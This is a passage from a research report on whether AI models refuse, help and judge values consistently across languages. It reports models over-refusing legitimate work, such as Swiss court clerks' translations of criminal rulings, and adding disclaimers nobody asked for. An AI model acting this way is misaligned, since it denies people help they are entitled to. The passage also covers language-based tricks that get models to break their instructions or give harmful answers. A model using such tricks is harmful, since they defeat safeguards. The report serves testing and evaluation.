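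A judge that works better in one language can create a gap by itself. Suppose the assistant refuses 20% of requests in both English and French, and the judge recognises 95% of the English refusals but only 85% of the French ones. The measured refusal rates will be 19% in English and 17% in French, so the assistant will appear more helpful in French. To correct for this, testers need a human-labelled sample in each language that is large enough to estimate how many refusals the judge misses.

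### What happened when national institutes tried it

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly ran a test of this kind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the results in January 2026 as the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. The testing took place around early 2025 on two open models that are now old, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so the exercise is more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to current models.

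The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 400 concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, 48 asked for private or sensitive information, and 251 tried to trick the model into breaking its instructions. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. A judge model labelled whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then checked the labels.

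By the human labels, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Each model's results in the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of its English results. The average gap between French and English was only about one point, but the gaps on some types of prompt were larger. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on requests for private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English at resisting the tricks. The private-information gap is weak evidence because it amounts to only two or three of 36 prompts. The gap in resisting the tricks amounts to between 20 and 25 of 251 prompts.

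The Korean team published counts that allow a McNemar test. Among the cases where the models responded differently in the two languages, the trick worked only in Korean 98 times and only in English 29 times. The statistic is 37.5, far beyond what chance would produce. Pooling two models tested on the same prompts overstates the evidence somewhat, but the result would still be statistically significant if the statistic were half as large.

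The institutes ran the test only once in most languages. Before the main test, they did three runs in English and two in Japanese, and considered the results consistent enough to rely on single runs. Without a figure for the variation between runs in each language, nobody can tell whether a gap as small as the French one is more than chance.

The judge and the human graders disagreed on 8.3% of labels in French, 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. On one set of 400 Japanese responses from one model, people counted 152 refusals and the judge counted 67, so a refusal rate of 38% would have appeared as 17%. The judge also missed 40 of the 81 responses that people found unacceptable, though it never rejected one that they accepted. In French, the judge and the human graders agreed on acceptability 97% of the time but disagreed about refusals about 8% of the time on two of the three prompt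 sets. That is too much error for a government with a 3-point margin to leave unchecked.

Disagreements most often arose when a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge tended to accept. Politeness also led to disagreements, because the models often avoided blunt refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi. In Farsi they tended to explain first and decline later, and the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start.

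The human labels also had weaknesses. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the model's identity and the judge's verdict. English and French annotators reached opposite conclusions about similar answers about disabling copyright protection because they disagreed on how much detail made an answer usable. In South Korea, the four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again.

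Some prompts had changed meaning in translation. An English request to "forge" handwriting became a much more innocent-sounding request to "copy" it in Malay. Others no longer tested what they were meant to test. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry, but the Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired.

The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, so much of the Telugu-English comparison was between two sets of English answers. Replying in the wrong language is itself a failure for a government, and graders need a separate label for it.

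The institutes recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, trying several judge models and sets of instructions, and having people review borderline cases. They also recommend blind grading, more than two labels and repeated runs in every language. Paired prompts limit how much can be adapted, because a tester can change a name or a poem but not the facts of a request.

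### Comparing long answers by translating them

Counting refusals doesn't show whether two long answers contain the same advice. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, propose translating every answer into English and comparing the translations, so that a tester can use grading tools that work well only in English. They tried this on 12 models in 30 languages, using a separate translation model.

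For factual questions, a judge model splits each answer into single claims and checks how many of them the other answer supports. Suppose the English answer about the fentanyl patches contains five claims and the French one contains three, all of which appear in the English. The French answer scores 3/3 for precision, because the English supports all its claims, and 3/5 for recall, because it omits two of the English claims. Gupta and colleagues measure consistency as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which here is 0.75.

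On 150 questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.68 across all languages and 0.74 for the Romance languages, which include French. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged 0.32. To see how much of the shortfall came from translation, the researchers translated some English answers into other languages and back, then compared them with the originals. The score was 0.93 for French and 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil, so even answers with the same content score below 1.

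That check compares an answer with itself, so it doesn't measure how much two separate English answers to the same question would differ. A tester needs that figure before attributing differences to the language, and could get it by running each English question twice and scoring one answer against the other.

Native speakers also rated how well the translations kept the information in the original answers, giving an average of 4.26 out of 5. Gupta and colleagues did not have translations rated for their second measure, which compares how much empathy a model expresses to people in distress, because they could not easily find clinicians for so many languages. The empathy scores are therefore less reliable, since a translation may keep the facts but lose the warmth.

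Translation can remove the differences that a government is looking for. If the assistant answers a French question in English, the translated set won't show that it used the wrong language. If it sends a worker in Moncton to the "conseil de prud'hommes", an employment court in France, a translator may write "labour tribunal" and hide the fact that the court is in the wrong country. A translator may also tidy up clumsy French, or turn "vous devriez" (you should) into "you must".

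Only the French answers carry this risk, because the English answers don't go through the translator. A tester can even this out by translating the English answers into French and back before grading. Both sets then show signs of machine translation, so it is harder for the grader to tell which language an answer was first written in. A bilingual reader should still check the original answers in every pair the grader marks as different, and in a random sample of the pairs it marks as the same.

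## Do models refuse the same requests in each official language?

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked for. An assistant that refuses 20% of French requests is much too cautious if people are asking how to return unused medicines, but much too permissive if they are asking how to build bombs.

### Whom the two errors harm

A model can err by refusing a legitimate request or by helping with a harmful one. Over-refusal mainly hurts the person asking. The resident who asks in French about the fentanyl patches and gets no answer has to ask someone else or leave them in the cabinet. This error probably most often affects people whose lawful business involves crime, drugs or sex, such as a nurse with a question about overdoses or a court clerk who has to translate a rape conviction.

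Harmful help is more likely to hurt someone other than the person asking. If a model writes a convincing scam letter in Slovenian, the victims will be people who read Slovenian, but a weapon built from a model's instructions can hurt people who speak any language. Sometimes the victim is the person asking, for example someone in a crisis who wants to know how to kill themselves.

Averaging the error rates for answering harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones can also hide a difference between languages. Suppose a model refuses both kinds of request 10 percentage points more often in French than in English. French speakers then get more protection from harmful answers and less help with legitimate questions, but the two differences cancel out in the average. The tester therefore needs separate sets of harmful and legitimate paired prompts, and a separate result for each. Political questions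 fit in neither set, because declining to take a side may be the right answer.

### Harmful requests

Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in languages with little digital text as in languages with plenty, according to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026). *Minionese* tested three small open models in 18 languages and found that the pattern persists. All three models refused most harmful requests in the languages with more text, but refusals fell sharply rather than gradually among those with less.

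Krasnodębska and colleagues give figures for official languages of the European Union. Besides the models they retrained, they tested the versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta released in 2024. The table shows how often each gave a harmful answer to a harmful prompt.

| Model | English | French | German | Italian | Slovenian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 34.6% |
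| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 7.4% | 5.6% |

A Swiss tester comparing German, French and Italian would find very little wrong with either model, but a tester in Slovenia would have to reject the smaller one. The larger model did slightly better in French and German than in English, so English is not always the safest language. The national AI safety institutes also found an average gap of only about one point between French and English.

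Developers publish results for newer models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the two errors separately. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The card's summary does not break down either result by language. When Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Mythos Preview on harmful requests in seven languages, including English and French, it found only minimal differences between them. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

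A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate in one language. If 2% of the harmless test prompts are in French, and the model refuses 10% of those and no others, its overall rate is 0.2%.

### Legitimate requests from a Swiss court

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers, and clerks and judges use them to draft translations and summaries. Documents in criminal cases can describe rape or child abuse in detail, and models sometimes refuse to process them. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem called TF-RefusalBench, after the court's French name, Tribunal fédéral.

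They began with more than 15,000 of the court's criminal rulings. A filter kept paragraphs of over 1,000 characters that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, which left 648 extracts. Three judge models then compared them in pairs, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 concerned sexual content or minors and 11 physical violence. The researchers were right to choose extracts for their severity and not for having provoked refusals, because otherwise the results would depend on which models had refused.

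Of the 100 original texts, 71 were in German and 29 in French. The researchers used a model to translate them so that each existed in German, French, Italian and English. The test therefore includes English, which is not an official language of Switzerland, and omits Romansh, the fourth official language. From each of the 400 resulting texts, the researchers made six translation requests and seven summary requests, or 5,200 prompts in total. They ran every prompt three times on five open models, and three judge models labeled each answer by majority vote.

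Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused a substantial share of requests. Apertus and Gemma 4 almost never refused but often added a disclaimer (an unrequested warning or comment about the sensitive content). Qwen3 did neither. The language the model had to write in made a large difference, as these rates for translations show.

| Model and behaviour | Into German | Into French | Into Italian | Into English |
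|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, refusal | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS, refusal | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3, disclaimer | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Apertus, disclaimer | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4, disclaimer | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

Llama's odds of refusing were more than seven times as high when translating into French as into German. GPT-OSS, by contrast, refused most often when translating into Italian, and Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English, about twice its rate in the other languages. A court that chose its model on English results alone would have ranked GPT-OSS ahead of Llama on refusals and missed that Llama refused more often in French than in German.

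Most of the apparent effect of the original's language on refusals comes from the output language. Llama refused 8.8% of translations from German and 5.4% of those from French. But translations from German can't be into German, the language in which Llama refused least, and translations from French can't be into French. Averaging Llama's refusal rates for the remaining output languages gives 7.9% for translations from German and 4.0% for those from French.

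Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the source text. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high with Llama and 2.6 times as high with GPT-OSS. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a refusal rate of 5% to 12%. If a French-speaking clerk and a German-speaking clerk each ask in their own language for a German translation of the same French passage, the French speaker is more likely to get a refusal.

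This is the most reliable evidence of a language effect in the study, because the passage and the requested translation stay the same. The differences between output languages are less certain, since machine translation may have made some versions of a passage milder than others. All the rates come from the hardest passages the researchers could find, so the court's staff would see far fewer refusals in routine work.

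### How much of it is chance

The models also responded inconsistently to identical prompts. Across all five models, 12.9% of prompts drew a refusal or disclaimer in one or two of three runs. Another 6.0% drew one every time, and 81.1% never did. Wuhrmann and colleagues calculate that chance accounts for 27% of the variation and stable differences between prompts account for the rest.

The true share is probably higher. The calculation treats the proportion of refusals in three runs as the model's actual refusal rate, but a prompt that a model refuses one time in ten will usually produce no refusals in three runs and so appear stable. Applying the usual small-sample correction to the published counts gives a share of about 41%, which means two runs of the same prompt would differ about 8.6% of the time.

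### Why disclaimers count

In one example, three models had to write an English summary of a passage about the abuse of a child. Llama refused. Gemma wrote the summary but added a content warning, and Qwen3 wrote only the summary. A test that counts only refusals would score Gemma and Qwen3 the same.

The difference matters to a court because a translation should contain only what the original contains. If the model adds that the passage describes a horrific act, the judge reads an opinion that no witness or party expressed. A clerk can delete the sentence, but may already have formed an impression from it. When such comments appear mostly in one language, its readers get more added commentary on the same case.

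Counting disclaimers as well as refusals can also change which language seems better served. Llama refused fewer translations into German than into Italian (1.9% against 4.6%). But it translated about 91% of the Italian requests without a disclaimer, against about 86% of the German ones.

Tests of a public assistant need a narrower definition, because some warnings are part of good advice. Telling the resident to keep fentanyl patches away from children is useful, but reminding them only in French that misusing opioids is a crime treats French speakers as suspects. A tester can ask graders whether a warning helps the person carry out the request or comments on the person for making it.

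The three judge models agreed almost perfectly on refusals (a kappa of about 0.98) and less closely on disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). They barely agreed on whether a translation had softened the text, so Wuhrmann and colleagues dropped that measure. The study therefore doesn't measure softening, although when the researchers read some of Llama's answers themselves, they found that it sometimes left out crucial details of an offence. A clerk could easily miss such an omission in a fluent summary, while a refusal would be obvious immediately.

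### When the user mentions a court

People who work with sensitive material often explain why they are asking, which can make a model more likely to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four models small enough for a law office to run on its own computer. They used 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with and without an opening sentence in which the user claims to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. They adapted that sentence from prompts that staff at such a court use.

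In English, the sentence made Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus refuse significantly more often. Qwen3 rarely refused anything. The researchers then translated the prompts and the sentence into French and German. Llama's refusals rose to about 2.8 times their previous level in French and 3.2 times in German. Apertus's refusals rose almost sixteenfold in French, from a very low starting point, but did not quite double in German. The researchers read German answers from Apertus and found no refusals that their software had missed.

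They repeated the experiment with 1,652 paragraphs from real judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, asking the models to extract the key information. The table gives the refusal rates of two of the models with and without the sentence.

| Language | Llama 3.1, without | Llama 3.1, with | Apertus, without | Apertus, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8% | 69.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| French | 12.5% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 19.3% |
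| German | 25.6% | 28.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Gemma and Qwen3 refused at most 0.5% of the paragraphs in any language. For the other two models, the language with the most refusals changed when the user added a sentence mentioning the court. Llama refused most often in German without that sentence and in English with it. Apertus refused at almost the same rate in all three languages until the sentence was added, and then refused nearly a fifth of the French paragraphs, which a test using only bare questions would have missed.

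Wuhrmann and colleagues found the opposite effect with the much larger Llama 3.3. They used a one-sentence background instruction to tell the model that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, and its refusals fell by about half on a sample of 500 prompts. Refusals fell further when the instruction was in the same language as the prompt. The two experiments differ in model size, task and who mentions the court. The last difference could matter because a model might give less weight to an unverifiable claim by a user than to an instruction from the organisation running it. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters, so a government can't assume that explaining the context will reduce refusals.

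### Requests that mix languages

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence. Someone in Moncton might ask in French how to throw away the patches but use the English name for them. A test that uses only all-English and all-French prompts doesn't measure how the assistant will treat that question.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, studied mixed-language prompts using 190 harmful requests. In each request, they marked one phrase stating what the user wants from the model and another describing the harmful activity. They translated one or both phrases into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. Their main comparison was between translating only the first phrase and translating only the second into the same language.

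With Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the choice of phrase changed the refusal rate by about 5.3 percentage points in three comparisons and by 0.5 points in a fourth. None of these differences was significant after Holm's correction. With Mistral Small 4, the difference was 13.7 points in Spanish, which remained significant after the correction, but only 2.6 points in Chinese. GPT-5.4 mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in every combination, so language could have made little difference to its refusal rate.

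The two phrases differ in length, so the effect may depend more on how much text is translated than on the phrase's role. Zhou and colleagues also tried 50 harmless requests and found no significant effect, but their estimates ranged from 8 points in one direction to 6 in the other. That sample is too small to show whether people who mix languages have harmless requests refused more often. The study also did not test French, so a Canadian government would have to run its own version.

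Their results also show why a tester should count harmful answers directly instead of inferring their number from the refusal rate. With one mixture of languages, Gemini refused 84.7% of the requests and gave usable harmful content in 11.6% of its answers. Some answers must have been neither refusals nor harmful, perhaps because the model misunderstood the request or replied too vaguely to be useful.

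### Why refusals differ between languages

Researchers most often explain these differences by uneven safety tuning. If most of the examples that teach a model to refuse are in English, it may learn to refuse less reliably in Slovenian. If the French examples include many refusals of anything sexual, it may become too cautious in French. Wuhrmann and colleagues and Kucherenko and colleagues both think something like this explains their results, but neither team reports examining any model's training data, so their explanation remains a guess.

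Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways a shortage of training text could affect refusals. A model may have been pretrained on too little text in a language to recognize that a request is harmful, or it may understand the language well but have been tuned on too few refusals in it. They tested neither possibility. The retraining experiments by Krasnodębska and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence, because the researchers changed the tuning data and the gaps between languages changed as a result.

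Other researchers study what happens inside the models. A model converts each request into long lists of numbers. Requests it refuses tend to shift these numbers in a particular direction, and the model refuses when the shift is large enough. One question is whether all languages share the same direction. If they do, safety training in English should carry over to other languages, whereas developers would have to train every language separately if each had its own direction.

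Ifebi and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that the direction is largely shared across languages. Their own experiments suggest why refusals can still fail. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only a model's internal numbers. Outside the least-resourced languages, the classifiers worked well, even in some languages where the model often gave harmful answers. In those languages, the model apparently represented the harm, but too weakly along the shared direction to trigger a refusal. In the least-resourced languages, the model often did not represent the harm clearly.

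This account fits the retraining results. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the larger Llama 3.1 model to refuse in English only, its average rate of harmful answers across 12 languages fell from 68% to 5%. That would be surprising if each language had an entirely separate refusal mechanism. The gaps that remained in Slovak and Slovenian suggest the connection is weaker in some languages. But Ifebi and colleagues measured every language against a direction they had found in English, so they could have missed a separate refusal signal in another language.

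A weak signal also can't explain the results from the Swiss court. Llama 3.3 refused the same passages far more often when writing in French than in German, although it had plenty of training text in both languages. It seems to have learned different habits for writing about the same material in each language, which again suggests that tuning is the cause.

### What refusal training can change

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained their models on pairs of answers to harmful requests, marking the refusal as better than the harmful reply. After training on all 12 languages, the larger model gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the test prompts on average, compared with 3.0% for the version Meta released. The smaller model's rate fell from 10.3% to 3.5%.

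When the researchers left out the English training examples, the larger model still gave harmful answers only 2.0% of the time, though the rate in Polish was 8.3%. They also trained copies of the smaller model on one language at a time. Training on French alone kept the rate below 14% in every language, while training on Latvian alone left it at 35% in English. Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, tended to improve together. A government might therefore improve refusals in a small language somewhat by using examples from a larger related language, but this would not help with a language like Inuktitut, which has no large relative.

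Training did little damage to the models' general knowledge. Scores on a multilingual exam mostly fell by less than 0.6 percentage points. The larger model still answered almost every prompt in the language of the question, but the smaller one did this much less often after English-only training, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages also caused some drops.

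The problem exists in released models too. GPT-OSS gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of the prompts in any of the 12 languages, the best result among the released models compared. But it almost always refused in English, with the same short apology. Even when refusing is correct, a German speaker gets an English reply that doesn't explain the refusal or suggest where to go for help. If the model misread a legitimate request, the person may not realize that they could rephrase it.

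Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it is hard to say whether their training would improve a public service. The preferred answer to every training prompt was a refusal, and a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on their harmful prompts. The exam and the writing tasks would have exposed such a model, but not one that refused only some legitimate requests from nurses and court clerks. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, safety training made a model less helpful mainly in the language of the safety examples. Training in all 12 languages could therefore make a model less helpful to every language group.

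Removing a model's refusals altogether is too risky for a government assistant that is open to the public, though a court may be able to accept the risk if only its own staff can use the model. When Wuhrmann and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3, it stopped refusing court documents in all four languages but also became much more willing to comply with harmful requests.

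## Do models make the same value judgments in each official language?

A model that answers every question can still treat language groups unequally, for instance by supporting a proposal in German and opposing it in Romansh. How often this happens varies widely by model and subject. Some models keep nearly all their judgments when the language changes, while others reverse a large share of them.

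### Forty-eight Swiss votes

The closest test is Joel Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, which uses 48 Swiss federal votes from March 2021 to March 2026, on subjects including a ban on face coverings, a climate law and electronic identity cards. Barmettler gave nine models text from the official booklet for each vote in all four national languages, and told them to answer with a single word for yes or no. The main test used only the booklet's short summary. A longer version added the factual background, and the longest also added the arguments for and against.

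Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the German summaries, so the main comparison covers the other eight models.

| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
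| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer between languages on one vote and Claude on three, while Llama did so on 20 and Mistral on 24. Llama approved almost everything in Italian. Mistral opposed most proposals in German and supported most of those it answered in Romansh. The differences between languages were significant only for Llama and Mistral, using McNemar's test corrected for the number of comparisons.

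That test can miss disagreements that cancel out. DeepSeek's yes rates differed by at most six points, yet its answers conflicted on nine of the 48 votes. A tester who compared only the yes rates would have thought it nearly as consistent as Claude.

Grok's 83.3% overstates its consistency across languages, because it answered no to almost everything. If its answers in the four languages were independent, with the same yes rates, all four would still agree on about 61% of the votes. The same calculation gives about 13% for GPT-5.4.

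Mistral's 50% consistency rate, on the other hand, is too high. The model refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and Barmettler dropped refusals before comparing answers. The 82% yes rate in Romansh rests on about 28 votes. Counting refusals as no would lower it to about 48%, still far above the 17% in German. If answering in one language and refusing in another counted as a difference, Mistral could have been consistent on at most 13 of the 48 votes, or 27%.

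Barmettler asked each question once, at temperature zero, so the study doesn't directly measure how much a model's answers vary within one language. Adding the longer booklet texts gives a rough idea, since it left 81% to 96% of a model's answers unchanged. Llama's and Mistral's answers changed far more often when the language changed, but the smaller gaps in the table could be ordinary instability. The title and date of each vote also stayed in German, so only the German prompts were in a single language.

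GPT-5.4, the most consistent model, may have benefited from memorizing vote results. Its answers matched the actual result in 97.9% of the votes, and a model that has memorized a result from its training text will probably repeat it in every language. It could be less consistent on new questions. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but for Llama and Command A, for example, the test covered only eight such votes each.

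Developers have since released new models, so the table is a poor guide to choosing one. It is better evidence that leading models released around the same time can differ greatly in how much the language affects their value judgments.

### Declining to answer in one language

Gemini refused 98% of the German summaries but 54% of the Romansh ones. Its refusal rate fell to 13% when it was given the full German booklet. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when it had more to read. With the two longer texts, it refused 50% to 73% of the French questions and 22% to 27% of the German ones, compared with under 9% in the other cases.

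These figures fit an older finding by Urman and Makhortykh, whom Barmettler cites, that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

A government assistant should usually decline to take a side, so Gemini came closer to the right policy with the German summaries than with the Romansh ones. But Barmettler's method doesn't show whether a model still explained the proposal and the arguments about it, because ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies were counted as refusals along with flat refusals. A fair summary of both sides would have received the same label as an apology with no content, although they are very different answers for a voter.

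### Do the differences match what speakers think?

The Swiss call the voting divide between their French-speaking and German-speaking regions the Röstigraben. If models learned each language group's opinions from that group's texts, their French and German answers should differ most on the votes that divided the two groups most.

Barmettler found no sign that the models' French–German gaps reflect the real gaps between cantons. The correlation was −0.23, which is not statistically significant and is negative where a positive one would be expected. With 48 votes, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so a weak link remains possible. Still, these results don't support defending the differences as respect for regional opinion.

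International comparisons have found similar results. Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to rate 13 kinds of conduct from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". They used the wording of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and asked each question ten times in each language. The ratings varied by language, but languages with similar ratings did not clearly belong to the same families. The ratings matched people's survey answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

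The pattern also depended on the subject. The model condemned cheating on taxes and dodging fares more uniformly than people do. On matters such as abortion, divorce and euthanasia, its ratings varied less between countries than people's did. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was stricter or more permissive than people outside the West on those matters, so only the finding of reduced variation is safe to rely on. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's ratings of it varied more, with many closer to the middle of the scale.

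These country scores can't show a Swiss government whether the model makes the same value judgments in each language, because they blend the languages. Switzerland's score is weighted about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian, matching each language's share of the survey's questionnaires. If the model had become much stricter in French and more permissive in German, the blended score could have stayed the same.

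Prompting a model in someone's language also seems to be a weak way to get answers that reflect their culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, sometimes asking them to answer from the perspective of a specific country. Naming the country brought the answers closer to its people's views than using its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

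### Moral dilemmas

Unlike survey questions, which ask for general opinions, dilemmas ask what someone should do in a particular situation. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They machine-translated three of their four collections of dilemmas. The fourth, UniMoral, contains judgments collected from people separately in each language, so translation can't explain its results.

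On UniMoral, the models matched people's judgments best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1. They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The largest gap is between English and Hindi, which are both official languages of India's central government.

The low Hindi score doesn't necessarily mean that the models hold different values in Hindi. The models may have understood the Hindi stories less well. The people judging the Hindi dilemmas may also have disagreed more, which would make their majority verdict harder to predict.

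Farid and colleagues then examined the explanations that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its judgments. In five languages, the explanations were mostly based on which action would have the best consequences. In Hindi, they were most often based on duties. Otherwise the explanations followed much the same steps in every language, even when the verdicts differed. A judge model classified the explanations, and an expert who checked 40 of the English and Hindi explanations broadly agreed with its labels. A model's written explanation does not always reflect how it reached its verdict, so similar explanations are weak evidence of similar values.

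The values of people in each language group also did little to predict the models' choices. UniMoral records how much the people who judged each dilemma care about things such as preventing harm, fairness and respect for authority. Concern about harm did not significantly predict the models' decisions in any of the six languages.

### Which questions divide the languages?

According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Moore and colleagues reported in 2024 that large models were fairly consistent across translations, though less so on controversial topics. Researchers have since examined which topics those are and how much of the variation comes from language rather than question format.

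In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) ask whether a multilingual model behaves like one person who speaks many languages or like many people who each speak one. They built the Multilingual European Value Survey from human-translated questions in the European Values Study. It covers Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Their experiment used 24 questions, each with five possible answers, mostly ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

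The researchers asked each question with its five answers in all 120 possible orders, with either letters or numbers as labels, and with three different prompt endings. Across eight languages, that makes 5,760 versions of each question. They tested more than 30 open models on ten of the questions, and the seven most consistent models on all 24.

To measure what the language contributed, Labat and colleagues used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if a model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. For a response R and a language L, the formula is:

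I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the model's answer when the prompt's language is unknown, and H(R | L) is the average uncertainty when it is known. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in every French prompt and disagrees in every German one. Its answers split evenly overall, so H(R) is 1 bit. Knowing the language removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the model instead agrees in 75% of the French prompts and 25% of the German ones, H(R) is still 1 bit, but H(R | L) is about 0.81 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

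Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model in the experiment, averaged 0.187 bits for language, very close to the second example. It averaged 0.211 bits for answer order, which should have no effect. Label type and prompt ending hardly mattered.

On this measure, language was more informative about the answer than option order in only three of the seven models. Labat and colleagues also report a normalised figure, which puts language ahead in all seven. Normalising makes sense because there are only 48 prompts for each order but 720 for each language, and answers in a small group can look more uniform than they are. However, their formula also divides by a quantity that is about twice as large for order as for language, because there are more orders. A standard correction for small groups reduces the figure for order by about 0.03 bits and the figure for language by almost nothing. Language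 then leads in four models and is roughly level with order in the other three.

Results differed widely between questions, which the averages do not show. In every language, all seven models mostly disagreed that employers should favour men over women. They agreed almost everywhere that same-sex couples make equally good parents and that they would support taxes to prevent pollution.

Answers differed most between languages on questions about work and family: whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether work should come before leisure, whether children must care for ailing parents and whether having children is a duty to society. On putting work before leisure, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. Even within a language, its answer to that question often changed with the format, so a single answer in French and a single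 one in German would be weak evidence of its usual position in either language.

Labat and colleagues suggest that tuning explains the contrast. Developers train models to avoid harm, and in their instructions they often class sexism and homophobia as harmful. They rarely specify whether work matters more than leisure, so a model's answer to that question may depend more on the texts it learned from in each language. The explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't easily account for one result. The models answered the question about favouring a country's own nationals for jobs much less consistently than the one about favouring men, although both practices disadvantage a group of people.

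If the explanation is right, a government that asks only about discrimination will get reassuring results. Its test should also include questions that developers probably gave little guidance on, such as how much adult children owe their parents.

### How large are the political differences?

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found hardly any differences between languages in the political opinions models expressed. They asked models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. Overall political stance did not differ significantly between English and any other language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models favoured more in German, Italian and Spanish than in English.

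In a second experiment, they tuned two models towards the left or the right using party manifestos written in English. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. This suggests that a developer can change a model's political behaviour in French without any French training examples, at least when the languages are closely related and have plenty of text.

Their first result may understate the problem. They analysed only the six of 15 models whose answers stayed consistent when the wording changed, and the models they excluded may be the most sensitive to language. Finding no significant differences also doesn't show that a model's answers are the same across languages. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

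Levy Yeyati and colleagues found larger gaps with the Political Compass, and their direction varied by model. On its economic scale, which runs from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points further right in French than in English. GPT-5.2, a much later model from the same developer, scored 1.7 points further left in French. A government that relied on a test of GPT-3.5 could therefore have been wrong about which language group would get more left-wing answers from GPT-5.2.

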